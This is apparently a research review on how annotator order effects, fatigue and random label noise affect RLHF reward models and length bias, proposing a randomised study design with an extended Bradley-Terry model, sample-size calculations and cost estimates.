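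A reward model that fits the shifted labels gives the favoured answer 0.12 more reward. In the ideal policy, this multiplies the odds of writing that answer instead of its rival by e^(0.12/β), which is about 3.3 when β is 0.1. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and have no data on how often such shifts occur, but their calculation shows why a developer might care about an order effect of only three percentage points.

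### Choices that annotators failed to recognise

Wenbin Wu's experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* concern noise. In one of them, 50 people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data and explained some of their choices. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for an explanation showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

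The 91% may make the labels look worse than they are. The swap came after the choice, and the page showed only one answer, so the experiment tested whether people remembered and recognised what they had chosen. Participants' explanations fitted the answer they had originally picked in 34.5% of the swaps and clearly drew on the substituted answer in only 21%. Most of the others were too vague to classify. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels just 56.1% of the time, which is better evidence of noise.

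### What random label errors do to a reward model

In a separate experiment, Wu randomly flipped some of the labels in 160,800 of Anthropic's pairs, then used the pairs to train reward models based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). Flipping about 16% of the labels for DeBERTa, and 33% for Gemma, halved the average score difference between chosen and rejected answers.

In the table, accuracy on held-out labels barely changed at first. The last column is the pooled correlation between an answer's score and its length.

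| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

In Wu's results, the ordinary correlation with length rose from 0.16 to 0.29. Wu describes the rise as 0.16 to 0.39, but 0.39 is a rank correlation, measured with 50% of the labels flipped, where the ordinary correlation was 0.15. At 50%, the labels contain no information, so any remaining link with length must come from the underlying language model or the training process.

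A small loss of accuracy can hide larger changes. A reward model trained with 10% of labels flipped reversed the preference of a model trained on the original labels on 11% of test pairs. Wu also used the models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and judged the picks with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. Even then, the scores that the picking model gave its selected answers kept rising with the number of candidates, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

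### Why noise could strengthen length bias

Random errors do not favour length in principle. Flipping a fraction s of the labels turns a probability p into s + (1 − 2s)p. With 30% flipped, an answer that people choose 60% of the time appears to win only 54% of the time. For close pairs, flipping multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − 2s, or 0.4 here, so the weights on length and correctness shrink by the same factor.

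That argument assumes unlimited data. With a limited dataset, a signal 0.4 times as strong needs about six times as many pairs for the same precision. Length is a single feature that differs in nearly every pair, so a model can still learn it from noisy labels. Correctness depends on many subtle cues, each of which may appear in only a few pairs, so label noise obscures them first. This could plausibly explain the rise from 0.16 to 0.29, and it fits Singhal and colleagues' suspicion that reward models rely on length when they can't learn clearer features. But these figures are pooled correlations, so they don't cleanly measure length bias.

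Order effects could therefore add to length bias if fatigue or changing context makes labels noisier and the reward model then gives length more weight. An order effect would have to be large to matter in this way. A three-point shift changes about 3% of labels, well below the smallest share that Wu tested.

However, order effects probably change mostly the labels on close pairs, and those labels seem to affect the model more. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, DeBERTa's preference reversed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when he flipped the 30% with the largest. But fatigue is likely to reverse far fewer close labels than Wu did.

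### Crossing order with correctness

Asking annotators whether order influenced them would not settle the matter. In a classic experiment that Wu cites, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and picked the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. A study therefore has to vary the order itself, and could do so as follows:

1. Write several answers to each prompt, as in the two-by-two test set, and have experts verify which are correct. Use them to make pairs whose longer answer is more correct and pairs whose longer answer is less correct.
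2. Choose prompts that fall into related groups, such as ten about parking fines. Randomly assign each annotator to see related prompts together or scattered through the session.
3. Shuffle the pairs separately for each annotator, and randomly choose which answer comes first. For annotators who see related prompts together, shuffle the groups and the pairs within them.
4. Show some pairs twice, far apart.
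5. Record the annotator, the time, the place in the session and the side on which each answer appeared.

Including both kinds of pair makes fatigue much easier to detect. In the earlier example of a tired annotator, the chance of choosing a longer but less correct answer rose from 33% to 45%, while the overall share of longer answers chosen rose by less than one percentage point. If the judgements were independent, a study would need about 260 judgements per period on pairs where the longer answer is less correct to have an 80% chance of detecting the first change. It would need more than 80,000 judgements per period to have the same chance of detecting the second.

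Shuffling the pairs separately for each annotator keeps a pair's position in the session from being confused with its content, which was the weakness of the tweet study, where every tweet kept one position. But Gailit and colleagues, who shuffled this way, suggest that the differing contexts may partly explain why their annotators' scores disagreed. A developer who judges label quality by agreement alone might therefore prefer a fixed order, which can make annotators agree because they share the same bias.

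The repeated pairs show how often people change their minds anyway. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators made the same choice three days later in 34 of 46 cases where they had called one answer much better, but in only 17 of 29 where they had called one slightly better. To isolate the effect of context, the study should repeat some pairs in a similar context and others in a different one, for example after a run of long, wrong answers. If agreement were 68% in similar contexts and 60% in different ones, detecting the difference would take about 560 repeats of each kind. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that full checks of this sort are expensive, but argue that even a small set of repeated items is informative.

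An annotator who keeps seeing constructed pairs in which the long answer has errors may learn to distrust long answers, which would make length bias look weaker than it is in ordinary work. Mixing in ordinary pairs would reduce this problem.

### Adding position and sequence to the Bradley-Terry model

Statisticians have long added an order term to the Bradley-Terry model, and *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) extends the same idea to other measured influences. For the study above, the model could be

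log-odds of choosing the longer answer = b + aC + pF + (b₁ + a₁C)T + (b₂ + a₂C)G + kW + u

- b and a are the effects of length and correctness. C is 1 if the longer answer is more correct and −1 if it is less correct.
- p is position bias. F is 1 if the longer answer appears first and −1 if it appears second.
- T runs from 0 for the first pair in the session to 1 for the last. b₁ and a₁ are the changes in the effects of length and correctness over the session.
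- G is 1 if related prompts appear together and 0 if they are scattered. b₂ and a₂ are the changes due to grouping.
- W is 1 if the longer answer in the previous pair was less correct and −1 otherwise. If k is negative, annotators become warier of long answers after seeing a bad one.
- u is the individual annotator's lean towards longer answers, which averages zero across annotators.

The first two terms, b + aC, are the score difference in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The tired annotator has b = 0.2, a = 0.9, b₁ = 0 and a₁ = −0.5.

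W describes the previous pair rather than the annotator's previous choice because someone who always likes long answers will choose many in a row, which would look like an effect of one choice on the next. The order of the pairs is random, so the previous pair does not depend on the annotator's tastes.

The term u accounts for the similarity among one person's judgements. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes the usual approach, which treats each person's deviation from the average as a random draw and estimates how much the deviations vary. Annotators probably differ in position bias too, so p could also vary from person to person.

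Random placement alone does not remove every effect of position. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that leaving out the position term makes a judge seem less sensitive to quality, even when each answer comes first equally often. When the answers are close in quality, the estimated sensitivity is multiplied by about 1 − D², where D is the judge's chance of picking the first of two equally good answers minus the chance of picking the second. With p = 0.4, D is about 0.2 and the estimate is only about 4% too low. For a judge who picks the first answer 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and the estimate falls to about 36% of the true value. Liu and colleagues confirmed the formula on AI judges. People's average lean seems small, so for them the term is mainly useful for identifying the few annotators who nearly always click on one side.

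The equation also assumes that position bias is the same for every pair. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) criticises this assumption in sport, where stronger players may make better use of an advantage such as playing white in chess. Position might likewise affect an annotator's choice more when both answers are very long, and adding a term to the equation could test for this.

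With this many terms, one or two may look significant by chance. The researchers should name the main comparison in advance and correct the others for multiple testing, as *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) does for the effects of formatting on votes at compar:IA.

### How many judgements the study needs

Suppose the main comparison is between grouped and scattered prompts, and the researchers want to detect a shift of 2.8 percentage points in the share of longer answers chosen. That is the size of the fall in hate speech labels that Beck and colleagues estimated over 50 tweets. For shares near 50%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the shift, the number of independent judgements in each arm is

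n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.028² = 5,000

Judgements from one person are not independent. If each annotator makes m judgements and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 judgements per annotator and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45. Each arm needs 17,250 judgements, or 345 annotators, so the whole study needs 690 annotators.

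| Correlation within an annotator | Design effect | Judgements per arm | Annotators per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5,000 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 7,450 | 149 |
| 0.05 | 3.45 | 17,250 | 345 |
| 0.10 | 5.90 | 29,500 | 590 |

The correlation is a guess and matters a lot, so a pilot should estimate it. Annotators who share an employer or a schedule may also resemble each other, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured this correlation in RLHF work. Randomly assigning individuals rather than whole teams stops such similarities from favouring one arm.

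Having each annotator make fewer judgements reduces the total needed. At 20 each, an arm needs only 9,750 judgements, but it also needs 488 annotators, and a session that short may end before fatigue sets in. Another design needs fewer judgements overall. Each annotator sees grouped prompts in one half of the session and scattered prompts in the other, with the order of the halves randomised. An annotator's consistent preference for longer responses then cancels out, and about 9,500 judgements from 190 people would be enough for the whole study. This assumes that the effect is similar for everyone and that the first half doesn't influence the second.

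A gradual drift is harder to detect than a difference of the same size between two arms, because most judgements come from the middle of the session. Detecting a steady change of 2.8 points from the first pair to the last would take about 27,400 judgements in total. The 34,500 judgements in the two-arm study would be enough to detect this drift.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a simpler rule for comparing two language models. About 2.63/δ² judgements give a 90% chance of detecting that a win rate differs from 50% by δ. Detecting a difference of 2.8 points therefore takes about 3,400 judgements. Comparing two arms with each other takes twice as many in each arm, because both shares are uncertain. Lee suggests estimating the effect from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements, but that wouldn't work here, because a share based on 100 judgements has a standard error of five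 points. It is better to decide in advance what size of shift would matter.

### What it would cost

The two-arm study's 34,500 judgements would take 1,150 hours at two minutes each, the pace of Wu and Aji's experts. At $14 an hour, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators' pay would be about $16,000 before platform fees. It would be about $170,000 at the $5 a pair that *PRIMEAPE* implies for slower work with written reasons. The version in which each annotator sees both layouts would cost about $4,400 at $14 an hour.

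Hurrying annotators would save money but might change what the study measures. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), people made about 41 comparisons between videos of an assistive robot in 30 minutes, or one every 44 seconds. The researchers report severe fatigue. One participant who made these comparisons first was still so tired during the next task that the fatigue distorted its workload ratings.

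### Changing the interface or training the annotators

If order or grouping matters, developers will want to know whether a different interface or better training would help. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows that both can change the preferences people state. After learning how many points each event was worth in a simple grid game, participants compared two routes for a vehicle. The researchers tried to get them to judge a route either by the points it collected or by how close its decisions were to the best available.

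Showing the relevant number beside each route moved people's choices towards the intended rule, although nobody told them to use it. Teaching people one of the rules beforehand also moved their choices towards it, with ten participants in each group. Rewording the question had significant effects only for some rules and settings. The points for each event stayed the same in every case, so the interventions changed how people turned that information into a choice.

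An annotation study must therefore keep its instructions, training and displayed information identical across arms. The results also suggest that developers could reduce length bias by training annotators to check correctness before considering detail, or by displaying a fact-check result beside each answer. But judging routes in a game with known points is much simpler than judging text, so both methods would need to be tested on text.

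*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) also recommends showing a list of options when people give a series of judgements, because a list conveys more information than a single rating or choice. This recommendation is based on a study of 360 people who judged text summaries and image colours with six interfaces. However, a list also gives the other options more chance to influence each judgement. Kern and colleagues suggest using several layouts in the same project, so that neither the training data nor the test data depends on a single layout.

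Training has limits too. When participants learned a rule in the grid game and then moved to a different game, the simpler rule carried over but the harder one did not. The researchers suspect that learning a demanding rule and then a new game tired participants. A long training session could likewise tire annotators before they judge their first pair.
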